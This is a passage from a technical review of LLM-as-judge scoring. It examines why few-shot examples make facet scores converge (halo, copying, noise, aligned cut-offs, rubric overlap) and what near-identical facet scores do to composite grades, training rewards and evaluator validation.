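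Other additions to a prompt can also improve overall scores but not facet scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared a bare scoring instruction with a full rubric on five open-weight models, measuring agreement with human scores by a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five, the full rubric raised agreement from 0.53 to 0.60 on essays with a single overall score but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24 on essays with six facet scores. This is only a loose parallel, because the prompts contained no scored examples and agreement with people doesn't measure how distinct the facet scores are.

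### Whether models use the scores in examples

A shared scale could arise only if the model uses the examples' scores, not just their topic and format. Most research on this question concerns classification, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, and the results are mixed.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the correct labels in examples with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell, so a model could benefit from examples while largely ignoring their scores. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined this finding and concluded that the importance of correct labels depends on the set-up, including model size and how wordy the prompt is. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) used examples similar to the item being classified and found that random labels significantly reduced accuracy on almost every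 dataset. The originality experiment is closest to this last case because its examples were solutions to the same problem.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, went further and flipped the labels in the examples, marking every positive review negative and every negative review positive. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, one of eight small models in the study.

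| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of eight tasks | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

Flipped labels had a large influence on the small model in Krishna Kumar's experiment. The model misjudged about 10% of the film reviews without examples, but gave the flipped label to 52.6% of them after seeing flipped examples. Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that examples refine what a small model already does and can't make it adopt reversed labels. Part of the evidence is an "override rate" of zero. The rate had to be zero, because it counts answers that are correct and also match the flipped labels, which are incorrect by definition.

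The idea of refinement fits some tasks better than others. With correct examples, the model kept its original answer for 89.8% of the film reviews but only 34.9% of the question pairs, where its accuracy nearly doubled. If examples do mostly refine what a model already does, a model whose facet scores already depend on a general impression might depend on it more. This is speculation, since none of these studies involved giving several scores to one item, but it would fit the originality experiment, where the models' facet scores were closer together than people's even without examples.

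### The nearest thing to a repeat

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) came closest to repeating the comparison. In its GER-Eval framework, five models scored 50 texts from each of four datasets, once with only a rubric and once with sample outputs and scores added. Each call covered one facet, so no facet score could influence another.

With the human-written rubrics, the examples raised the correlation with human scores in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and lowered it in six. Many of the changes were too small to mean much with 50 texts. GPT-4o's correlation rose only from 0.55 to 0.58 on SummEval, for example, though it rose from 0.14 to 0.30 on biomedical summaries.

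The agreement among the five models is more informative. With examples, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell for 14 of the 19 qualities they scored. It should have risen if the examples gave every model the same scale or removed a lot of noise. On SummEval, alpha fell from 0.51 to 0.43 for coherence and from 0.60 to 0.52 for consistency. On a dataset of dialogue replies that also had an overall score, the examples raised alpha for that score from 0.71 to 0.75 and lowered it for three of the five facets.

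This is evidence against any explanation in which examples simply make all scores steadier. But alpha also falls when the models' average scores move apart, so the models may still have ranked the texts as similarly as before.

Siro and colleagues don't report correlations between facets, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the originality experiment. But they have the scores needed to calculate those correlations with and without examples, and none of the facets were scored jointly. If the correlations were higher with examples, copying could not be the reason.

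### Copying the first score

The originality score came first in both conditions, so copying can explain the rise only if the model copied more when given examples, perhaps because they made it more certain of its first score.

An earlier score doesn't force later ones to match it. The prompt asked for cleverness last, after three other scores, yet without examples cleverness was GPT-4o-mini's weakest predictor of originality. The effect of a number in the prompt also varies by model. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) showed six small models a low or a high irrelevant number and compared the probabilities they then gave to each answer from 0% to 100%. The higher number usually raised the expected answer, but by very different amounts.

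Separate scoring rules out copying, and facets still influence one another without it. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* measures this influence with a statistic called CorrGap:

1. Take all the texts with the same human score on one facet, such as fluency.
2. Split them into a half whose other facets have a similar standing and a half whose other facets are much better or worse.
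3. Do the same for every other fluency score, and combine the matching halves.
4. Correlate the model's fluency scores with the human ones in each group. CorrGap is the difference between the two correlations.

A model that judged fluency alone should be about equally accurate in both groups. If it mixes in other qualities, it will do worse on texts that are fluent but otherwise poor. Ten models scored the SummEval summaries with a separate call for each facet, writing an analysis before each score. Nine of them, including GPT-5.4 mini, had a significant gap in accuracy between the groups on all four facets.

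The study also tried several changes to the prompt. The table gives the average gap over four datasets, in hundredths of a correlation.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | 18.3 | 16.1 | 16.4 |
| Separate scoring, with an instruction to ignore other facets | 18.6 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| Joint scoring | 18.9 | 15.2 | 20.5 |
| Separate scoring, with remarks about other facets cut from the analysis | 16.4 | 14.2 | 13.9 |

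Joint scoring made the problem clearly worse only for Qwen3-32B. Most of the gap was there without it.

CorrGap may overstate the problem. People are more likely to have misjudged a text whose fluency score is out of line with its other scores, and even a perfect model would disagree with a mistaken score. Two checks suggest that rating mistakes aren't the main cause of the gap. Human raters agreed with one another about equally well in both groups. FactScore, which checks each claim in a summary against the source, also had no significant gap for consistency, although it was compared with the same human scores.

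Separate scoring roughly halved the residual correlations in Sunkavalli's essay test, which suggests a larger role for copying than these results do. So copying probably contributes in some models, but facet scores can converge without it.

### Less noise

Random error lowers correlations, so steadier scores would raise them. But if the errors are independent, removing them can only bring a correlation up to its true value. Steadier scores could therefore produce a correlation of 0.99 only if the model's underlying judgements of a facet and of originality already correlated at 0.99 or more.

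The accuracy figures allow a rough test. One model's originality scores correlated with the engineers' at 0.60 without examples and 0.74 with them. If less noise was the only change, the reliability of the model's scores must have grown by a factor of $(0.74/0.60)^2 = 1.52$. Reliability can't exceed 1, so it was at most 0.66 without examples. If the facet scores were equally noisy, an underlying correlation of 0.99 would then have been measured as $0.99 \times 0.66 = 0.65$. That seems too low, because the models' correlations without examples were generally well above people's, which reached 0.67. For the other model, whose accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.76, the same calculation gives 0.77, which is harder to rule out.

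Random variation between runs is also unlikely to cause so much noise, because models can repeat their scores almost exactly at a temperature of 0. Examples could still remove fixed errors, such as always misjudging the cleverness of one particular idea. Rewording the prompt slightly and scoring the ideas again would reveal such errors, but repeating the same prompt would not.

This explanation also predicts that facet correlations rise most where examples improve accuracy. Examples don't always improve it. In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025), they improved the correlation with research quality scores in six of ten cases. Llama 4 did poorly, possibly because it sometimes scored all five articles in the prompt instead of just the last one. Measuring facet correlations in models that gain nothing from examples would help test the explanation.

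Human essay ratings show that near-perfect correlations can involve shared errors even after a lot of averaging. In the reference scores that Bannò and colleagues built from twelve raters, overall quality correlated at 0.993 with complexity. A single rater's scores correlated with these reference scores at 0.77 for complexity and 0.79 for overall quality, on average. If the reference is treated as a plain average of $n$ raters, and any two raters correlate at $\rho$, one rater correlates with it at

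$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

This gives a $\rho$ of about 0.56 for complexity and 0.59 for overall quality. Averages of twelve such raters have a reliability of about 0.94, so if the errors in the two sets of scores were independent, their correlation should not exceed about that value. The actual correlation was 0.993, which implies that raters who overrated an essay's general quality also tended to overrate its complexity. They had given the overall score first, as the models did in the originality experiment.

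### Aligned cut-offs

Scored examples can change a model's scores substantially. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, began their study after a single example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers from a financial adviser chatbot. When they added a reference answer marked 5 to the prompts of five models, 35% to 49% of the scores changed. Listing the rubric's score levels in reverse order changed 22% to 46% on the same datasets, so part of this effect is ordinary sensitivity to the prompt. The reference answer also gave the model more than information about the scale, because it showed a good response to the question being graded.

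Using fewer distinct scores usually lowers the correlation between facets. Suppose two facets have finely graded, bell-shaped scores that correlate at 0.80. If a model then reports each facet only as above or below average, the correlation drops to 0.59. So although GPT-4o-mini gave most ideas a 2 for originality, that can't produce a correlation of 0.99 by itself. The model also didn't simply repeat the scores in the examples, which were 1, 3 and 5.

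Differences between cut-offs matter more. Suppose a model ranks ideas in the same order for cleverness and originality, but calls the top 20% clever and the top 50% original. The two yes-or-no verdicts would correlate at 0.50. If examples led the model to use the same cut-off for both, the correlation would rise to 1, even though its rankings had not changed. More scores would also match exactly, as happened in the originality experiment.

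This has not been tested, but it would be easy to check with a model that reveals its output probabilities. Haldar and colleagues and Bannò and colleagues both used those probabilities to calculate an average score before rounding. If these unrounded scores correlated at 0.99 without examples, the facets had already merged and rounding had obscured the overlap.

Varying the example would help too. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) inserts a correct answer, an incorrect one, one of each, or an answer from another category, each with a score the judge gave it earlier. The method uses a single score, but the same variations would work with facets.

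### Overlap between originality and its facets

If originality is the sum of uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness, it must correlate with each of them. Suppose it is the plain average of three facets, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ with the others. The average has a variance of $(1+2\rho)/3$, which is also its covariance with each facet. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1+2\rho}{3}}$$

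If the facets correlate at 0.50, this gives a correlation of 0.82 for an honest rater. It gives 0.99 only if they correlate at 0.97. So overlap can explain a high correlation but not a nearly perfect one, unless the facets have already merged for some other reason.

Uneven weights make little difference to this. If uncommonness made up 90% of originality and the other two facets 5% each, its correlation with originality would be above 0.99, but the correlations for the other two would fall to 0.55. The average correlation across the three facets is highest when the weights are equal. The examples raised all three correlations, so they can't simply have shifted weight from one facet to another.

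The prompt's definitions overlapped to some extent. The definition of uncommonness included a warning against rewarding an idea that is "just strange rather than original", so the model had to consider originality when it rated uncommonness. GPT-4o-mini also used the facets to justify its originality scores. It called flashcards on a phone's lock screen a clever approach but a somewhat familiar concept, "which affects its remoteness". But the definitions were the same with and without examples, so this overlap can't account for the increase.

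Human scores show that facets normally differ despite their overlap. In *ICLE++*, all ten essay traits correlated with overall quality, although many correlated only weakly with one another. Overlap alone could produce that pattern. If overall quality were the average of ten traits that correlate at 0.30, each trait would still correlate with it at 0.61. In the originality experiment, people's facets correlated at 0.45 or more, so the same calculation predicts correlations with originality of about 0.80. The highest observed correlation was 0.67. Noise could explain the difference, as could other things people consider when judging originality.

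### How much of a facet score is the overall impression?

A simple model shows how strong a halo would have to be to produce these correlations. Let a facet score be $w$ parts overall impression and $1-w$ parts true facet, with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.60 between the two. The formula for anchoring in joint answers then applies here as well:

$$r = \frac{w+0.6(1-w)}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2+1.2\,w(1-w)}}$$

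| Weight on the overall impression | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.84 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.89 sounds high, but half of such a facet score still comes from the facet. At 0.99, only 16% does.

Rounding can remove even the small difference that remains. Suppose an idea deserves a 4 for originality, the overall score, and a 2 for cleverness. If originality has a weight of 0.50 in the cleverness score, that score is 3. If the weight is 0.84, the score is 3.68, which rounds to 4. At that weight, a whole-number facet score differs from the overall score only if the true scores are four points apart, the full width of the scale. The near-identical scores in the originality experiment could therefore come from a model that still distinguishes the facets slightly, with rounding hiding the differences.

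A shared scale and copying would both increase $w$, so the mixing model can't show how the overall impression gets into the facet score. Haldar and colleagues may have found an internal counterpart to this mixing when they looked for features in models' activations that track the quality of summaries. In Gemma 3, the counts for the four facets add up to 282 but include only 140 different features, because many track quality on several facets. In Qwen 3.5, the counts add up to 236 but include only 142 different features. The shared features could carry a general impression, but they could also reflect that summaries with one fault often have others.

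### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Testing a few changes to the original prompt would narrow down the causes. Each test should use the same ideas and the same model, and compare the changed prompt with both the standard three-example prompt and the prompt without examples. In the separate calls, the examples should keep their originality scores, because otherwise two things would change at once.

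Results from examples whose facet scores disagree would be ambiguous, because these examples show the model later scores that differ from the first and so could weaken copying as well as a shared scale. Scoring each facet separately would distinguish the two explanations. Shuffling the example scores is useful because a shared scale doesn't have to be correct. If accuracy fell but the facet scores stayed close together, homogenisation would not depend on what makes the examples helpful.

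The table shows what each explanation predicts for the correlations between facets and originality, compared with the standard three-example prompt. Every entry is an inference, because no one has published any of these experiments.

| Change to the prompt | Shared scale | Copying | Less noise | Aligned cut-offs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples scored on every facet | Fall | Stay high | Stay high | Fall if the examples set different cut-offs | Stay high |
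| Examples whose facets disagree | Fall sharply | May fall | Stay high | May fall | Stay high |
| Shuffled example scores | Stay high, with lower accuracy | Stay high | Fall towards the level without examples | Unclear | Stay high |
| Facets first, originality last | Stay high | Fall, most for the first facet | Stay high | Stay high | Stay high |
| A separate call for each score | Stay high | Fall | Stay high | Stay high | Stay high |

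## What near-identical facet scores do to a multi-facet grade

Evaluators often combine facet scores into a grade, and near-identical scores have the same effect on that grade whatever caused them. Suppose an evaluator scores essays for argument, evidence, structure and grammar, and every pair of facets has the same correlation, $r$. The table compares $r = 0.50$ with $r = 0.99$.

| Four equally correlated facets | $r = 0.50$ | $r = 0.99$ |
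|---|---|---|
| Effective number of facets | 2.3 | 1.02 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.80 | 0.997 |
| Correlation between two totals with very different weights | 0.76 | 0.996 |
| Typical gap between two facets, in standard deviations | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The 0.99 in the originality experiment was the correlation between a facet and the overall score, not between two facets. Two facets that each correlate at 0.99 with the same overall score must correlate with each other at 0.96 or more, so the last column is close to a real case.

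### The effective number of facets

Principal component analysis rewrites four columns of scores as four uncorrelated ones. When the facets are equally correlated, the first new column contains what they share and has a variance of $1+3r$. The other three contain the differences between facets and have a variance of $1-r$ each. The participation ratio counts how many of these columns matter. It squares the sum of the variances $\lambda_i$ and divides by the sum of their squares. For $k$ equally correlated facets,

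$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum\lambda_i^2} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r^2}$$

At $r = 0.50$, the variances are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the ratio is $16/7 \approx 2.3$. At $r = 0.99$, the variances are 3.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the ratio is 1.02, so the evaluator's four scores contain about as much information as one.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the same measure to raters instead of facets, and reports about 2.1 effective dimensions for three people's ratings of task quality. *PReMISE* (2026), which audits rubrics for LLM judges, lists having more than one effective dimension as one sign of a useful rubric. If such a rule is applied with the participation ratio, it needs a threshold somewhat above 1, because four facets that correlate at 0.99 have a ratio of 1.02 and would otherwise pass.

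### Higher reliability, less information

By contrast, Cronbach's alpha, the consistency measure used on Arena-Hard Auto, rises as the facets become more correlated. For four equally correlated facets, it is 0.80 at $r = 0.50$ and 0.997 at $r = 0.99$. A developer who used alpha to choose between two prompts would pick the one with near-identical facet scores, because mistakes shared across facets raise alpha.

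Accuracy can fall as alpha rises. If each facet correlates at $a$ with an expert's grade, the average of the facets correlates with that grade at

$$a\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

With $a = 0.50$, the average of four facets reaches 0.63 at $r = 0.50$ but only 0.50 at $r = 0.99$, which is almost no improvement on a single facet.

The weights stop mattering too. Suppose one school puts 0.7 of the weight on argument and 0.1 on each other facet, while another puts 0.7 on grammar and 0.1 on the rest. Multiplying the two sets of weights facet by facet and adding gives 0.16. Doing the same with either set and itself gives 0.52. The two schools' totals therefore correlate at

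$$\frac{r+0.16(1-r)}{r+0.52(1-r)}$$

That is 0.76 at $r = 0.50$, so the two schools would rank many essays differently. At $r = 0.99$ it is 0.996, so the choice of weights would barely affect the ranking.

### Feedback on one essay

Suppose scores on every facet average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and an essay has a good argument and poor grammar. If the facets correlate at 0.50, the essay might get 4 for argument, 3 for evidence, 3 for structure and 2 for grammar. At this correlation, about one essay in 22 would have a two-point gap between two particular facets.

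At a correlation of 0.99, differences between facets are only about a seventh as large. If each score moves towards the essay's own average in that proportion, the profile becomes 3.14, 3, 3 and 2.86, which rounds to four 3s. An essay that was average on every facet would get the same scores, so the student with poor grammar would not learn from them that grammar is the problem.

The plain average is 3 in both cases, so checking totals would not reveal the loss. The loss appears only when the facets are weighted unequally. The school that favours argument would give the original profile 3.6 and the school that favours grammar would give it 2.4, but both would give the rounded profile 3.

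### Averaging many facets to steady a total

Someone who needs only a total may not mind losing the differences between facet scores. The forum post *Making LLM Graders Consistent* recommends having the model devise a dozen or two criteria, keeping them fixed, scoring each from 1 to 10 and averaging the scores. Individual scores may vary from call to call, but their average should vary less. On this view, the criteria can overlap or be somewhat arbitrary, because their quality affects accuracy much more than consistency.

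Whether averaging helps depends on how the errors correlate. If each of $k$ facet scores has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors correlate at $\rho_e$, the error variance of their mean is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho_e}{k}$$

| Correlation between errors | Error variance left after averaging 12 facets | Equivalent number of independent scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 12 |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 1.8 |
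| 0.90 | 90.8% | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 99.1% | 1.01 |

When facet errors correlate at 0.99, averaging 12 facets removes less than 1% of the error variance. Adding more facets wouldn't help, because the remaining share cannot fall below the error correlation $\rho_e$.

The post's advice is still reasonable for noisy scores. It suggests separate calls, which should make random errors more independent, and it mainly addresses differences between calls. Two facets that measure the same thing could still make a total less noisy if their errors were independent. But near-identical scores have either very little error or mostly shared errors, so averaging them removes little error.

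*Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* reports a related test in which three models each wrote five analyses and scores for every text and facet, and the most common score became the final one. Rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, by 0.006 to 0.015. CorrGap, the accuracy a model loses on texts whose facets diverge, also rose for all three models, but by only 0.005 to 0.007, which is too little to mean much. Repetition seems to have removed some random error without stopping other facets from influencing the score.

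### Three near-copies and one distinct facet

Rubrics often contain a few similar facets and one or two that differ from the rest, as conciseness did on Arena-Hard Auto. Suppose argument, evidence and structure correlate at 0.99 with one another, and grammar is unrelated to all three. A plain average then effectively counts one judgement three times, and grammar accounts for only 10% of the variance in the total despite having 25% of the weight.

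Whitening corrects for this by transforming the scores into uncorrelated ones before adding them. In the example, it would restore grammar's share of the variance to 25%. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used it to combine yes-or-no criteria written for each question. The table shows how often two judges picked the better of two answers with the same method of writing criteria but different weights.

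| Weights | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, human preferences | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Whitened | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

JudgeBench has only 350 pairs here, so GPT-4o's gain of 3.3 points over equal weights amounts to about 12 pairs. The human preference set has about 10,200 pairs, which makes the gain of 2.5 points there more convincing. So weights can matter when some criteria are more closely correlated than others. Whitening doesn't change an equally weighted rubric in which every pair of facets correlates at 0.99, because the weights stay equal.

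### Correlated facets that still affect decisions

Facets can correlate quite strongly and still be worth scoring. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had three AI research agents each complete 70 management consulting tasks. Former consultants, not an LLM evaluator, scored the 210 responses from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution precision and format.

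The ten correlations between facets ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, with a mean of 0.60. Their participation ratio is about 2.0, close to the two or three underlying factors that Asthana and colleagues infer. Reweighting the benchmark's combined score, which also includes automatic checks, changed each agent's average by less than 1.5 points out of 100.

The facets had more influence on acceptance. A response passed if its facet scores averaged at least 2.5, none was zero, and it met at least 80% of the automatic checks. Twelve rejected responses had met enough of the checks and had exactly one facet below 2. That facet was execution precision in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three, but never analytical rigour or relevance.

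Asthana and colleagues treat the low facet as the sole cause of each rejection, but their rule has no cut-off at 2. A response with scores of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2 would still fail if the 1 became a 3, because its average would be only 2.2. A single low facet could therefore explain at most twelve rejections. The cases do show that facets with a typical correlation of 0.60 can fail one at a time.

Suppose two facets have bell-shaped scores with correlation $r$, and each has a pass mark at its average. They would give different verdicts on $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of the texts, which is 30% at $r = 0.60$ and 4.5% at $r = 0.99$. At $r = 0.99$, most of the different verdicts would come from tiny score differences near the pass mark, so they would be poor grounds for rejecting a text.

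### Surgical feedback, where the facets stayed apart

An LLM evaluator can score facets jointly without homogenising them. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 4,210 remarks that surgeons made to trainees during robot-assisted operations. The model scored each remark from 1 to 5 for encouragement, urgency, actionability, timeliness, clarity and reflection in a single answer.

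The mean absolute rank correlation between facets was 0.26, and the highest was 0.63, between urgency and actionability. The participation ratio was about 3.9 out of 6, compared with 2.0 out of 5 for the consulting scores.

A model trained on the six facet scores also predicted which remarks would lead trainees to change their behaviour, with an AUROC of 0.75. (This is the chance that it ranks a random remark that led to a change above a random one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.50.) Each extra point for reflection went with a 28% lower rate of behaviour change but a 34% higher rate of verbal acknowledgement. Each extra point for timeliness went with a 24% higher rate of behaviour change but a 12% lower rate of acknowledgement. Six near-copies of one score could not have produced these opposite patterns, and a single total would have hidden them.

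The correlations are low partly because of how the researchers chose the facets. Five runs of GPT-4o proposed 27 candidate facets, and the researchers scored every remark on all of them. They then grouped the candidates that produced similar scores and wrote one definition for each group. Sixteen candidates, including four versions of clarity, were merged into actionability. A rubric built this way should have lower correlations than one whose similar facets haven't been merged.

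The facets were also less alike than facets of originality. A surgeon who shouts "stop" is urgent but not encouraging, and neither quality depends much on whether the remark was good overall.

Unlike the prompt in the originality experiment, this one had scored examples for every facet, and some of them gave the same text different scores on different facets. For example, "Good." gets a 3 for encouragement and a 1 for clarity. This fits the idea that facets merge when examples supply only one shared scale, but it doesn't test that idea.

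### Facet scores as training rewards

Developers also use facet scores to train models, and when the scores are near-copies, one improvement can look like two. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained small models on a weighted mix of helpfulness and a second facet. The training data came from HelpSteer, where people scored the facets, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored them.

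Before this training, each starting model answered 400 prompts. ArmoRM, a model built to score answers, rated them on both facets, and the researchers correlated the two sets of scores. They then trained a model at each of several weights and had ArmoRM score the results.

| Second facet | Source of training scores | Correlation with helpfulness before training | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
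| Correctness | People | 0.98 | Both facets rose at every weight |
| Coherence | People | 0.91 | Both facets rose at every weight |
| Complexity | People | 0.10 | Both facets rose at two of five weights |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.88 | Second facet fell at every weight |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | Second facet fell at every weight |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | Second facet fell at every weight |

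Correctness rose along with helpfulness, but ArmoRM supplied both the correlation between them and the scores after training. If its correctness score is nearly a copy of its helpfulness score, the joint rise may be one improvement measured twice. The human scores offer some separate support for the correlation, because they favoured different answers on the two facets in only 2.7% of pairs, but they could contain halo too.

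High correlations did not guarantee that both scores would rise on UltraFeedback. Many of the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers, and when Tsoi and Dönmez limited the repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. A correlation measured before training may not hold for the answers a model gives afterwards. Each result comes from a single training run.

Removing the correlation mathematically can make things worse. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, whitened several rewards before adding them. Simple rules produced these rewards, not an LLM evaluator, but the arithmetic would be the same for facet scores. With two rewards weighted $a$ and $b$, where $a > b > 0$, whitening gives the lighter one a negative weight whenever

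$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

In a maths task, accuracy had a weight of 1.0 and format 0.3, so whitening makes the format weight negative when the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. The correlation was about 0.98, which turns the weights into 2.94 and −2.01 and penalises a correct answer for being properly formatted. During training, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used several rewards for writing tasks, including a model's rubric scores, a preference score and answer length. Whitening lowered the average correlation among these rewards during training. The trained model got better at writing and following instructions, but the method also rescaled each reward, so the improvement can't be credited to lower correlation alone.

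Whitening is riskiest when facet scores are nearly identical. With four facets whose scores correlate at 0.99, it magnifies the differences between them about 20 times relative to what they share. If those differences are mostly noise, the noise then strongly affects training.

### Checking a multi-facet evaluator

1. Collect a few hundred texts of the kind the evaluator will grade, including some that are good on one facet and bad on another. With 200 texts, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.87 to 0.92.
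2. Score them with the exact prompt planned for real use, then again with slightly different wording. If a facet's scores change a lot, its low correlations with other facets may be noise.
3. Correlate the facets with one another and with any overall score, using single texts instead of system averages. Calculate the participation ratio, and don't use alpha as evidence that the facets are distinct.
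4. If human facet scores exist for the same texts, compare the correlations, since some links between facets are real, and calculate CorrGap. Keep its separate split at each human score, because without that step the measure wrongly flagged a specialised fact-checker with two of three models.
5. Rerun the evaluator without scored examples, then with examples scored on every facet, and then with a separate call for each facet. Change one thing at a time.
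6. Damage one quality in some of the texts. The matching score should fall and the others should stay about the same.
7. If some facets are still near-copies, merge them and report fewer scores. If only a total is needed, try a single overall question in several wordings and check whether the facets predict human grades any better.
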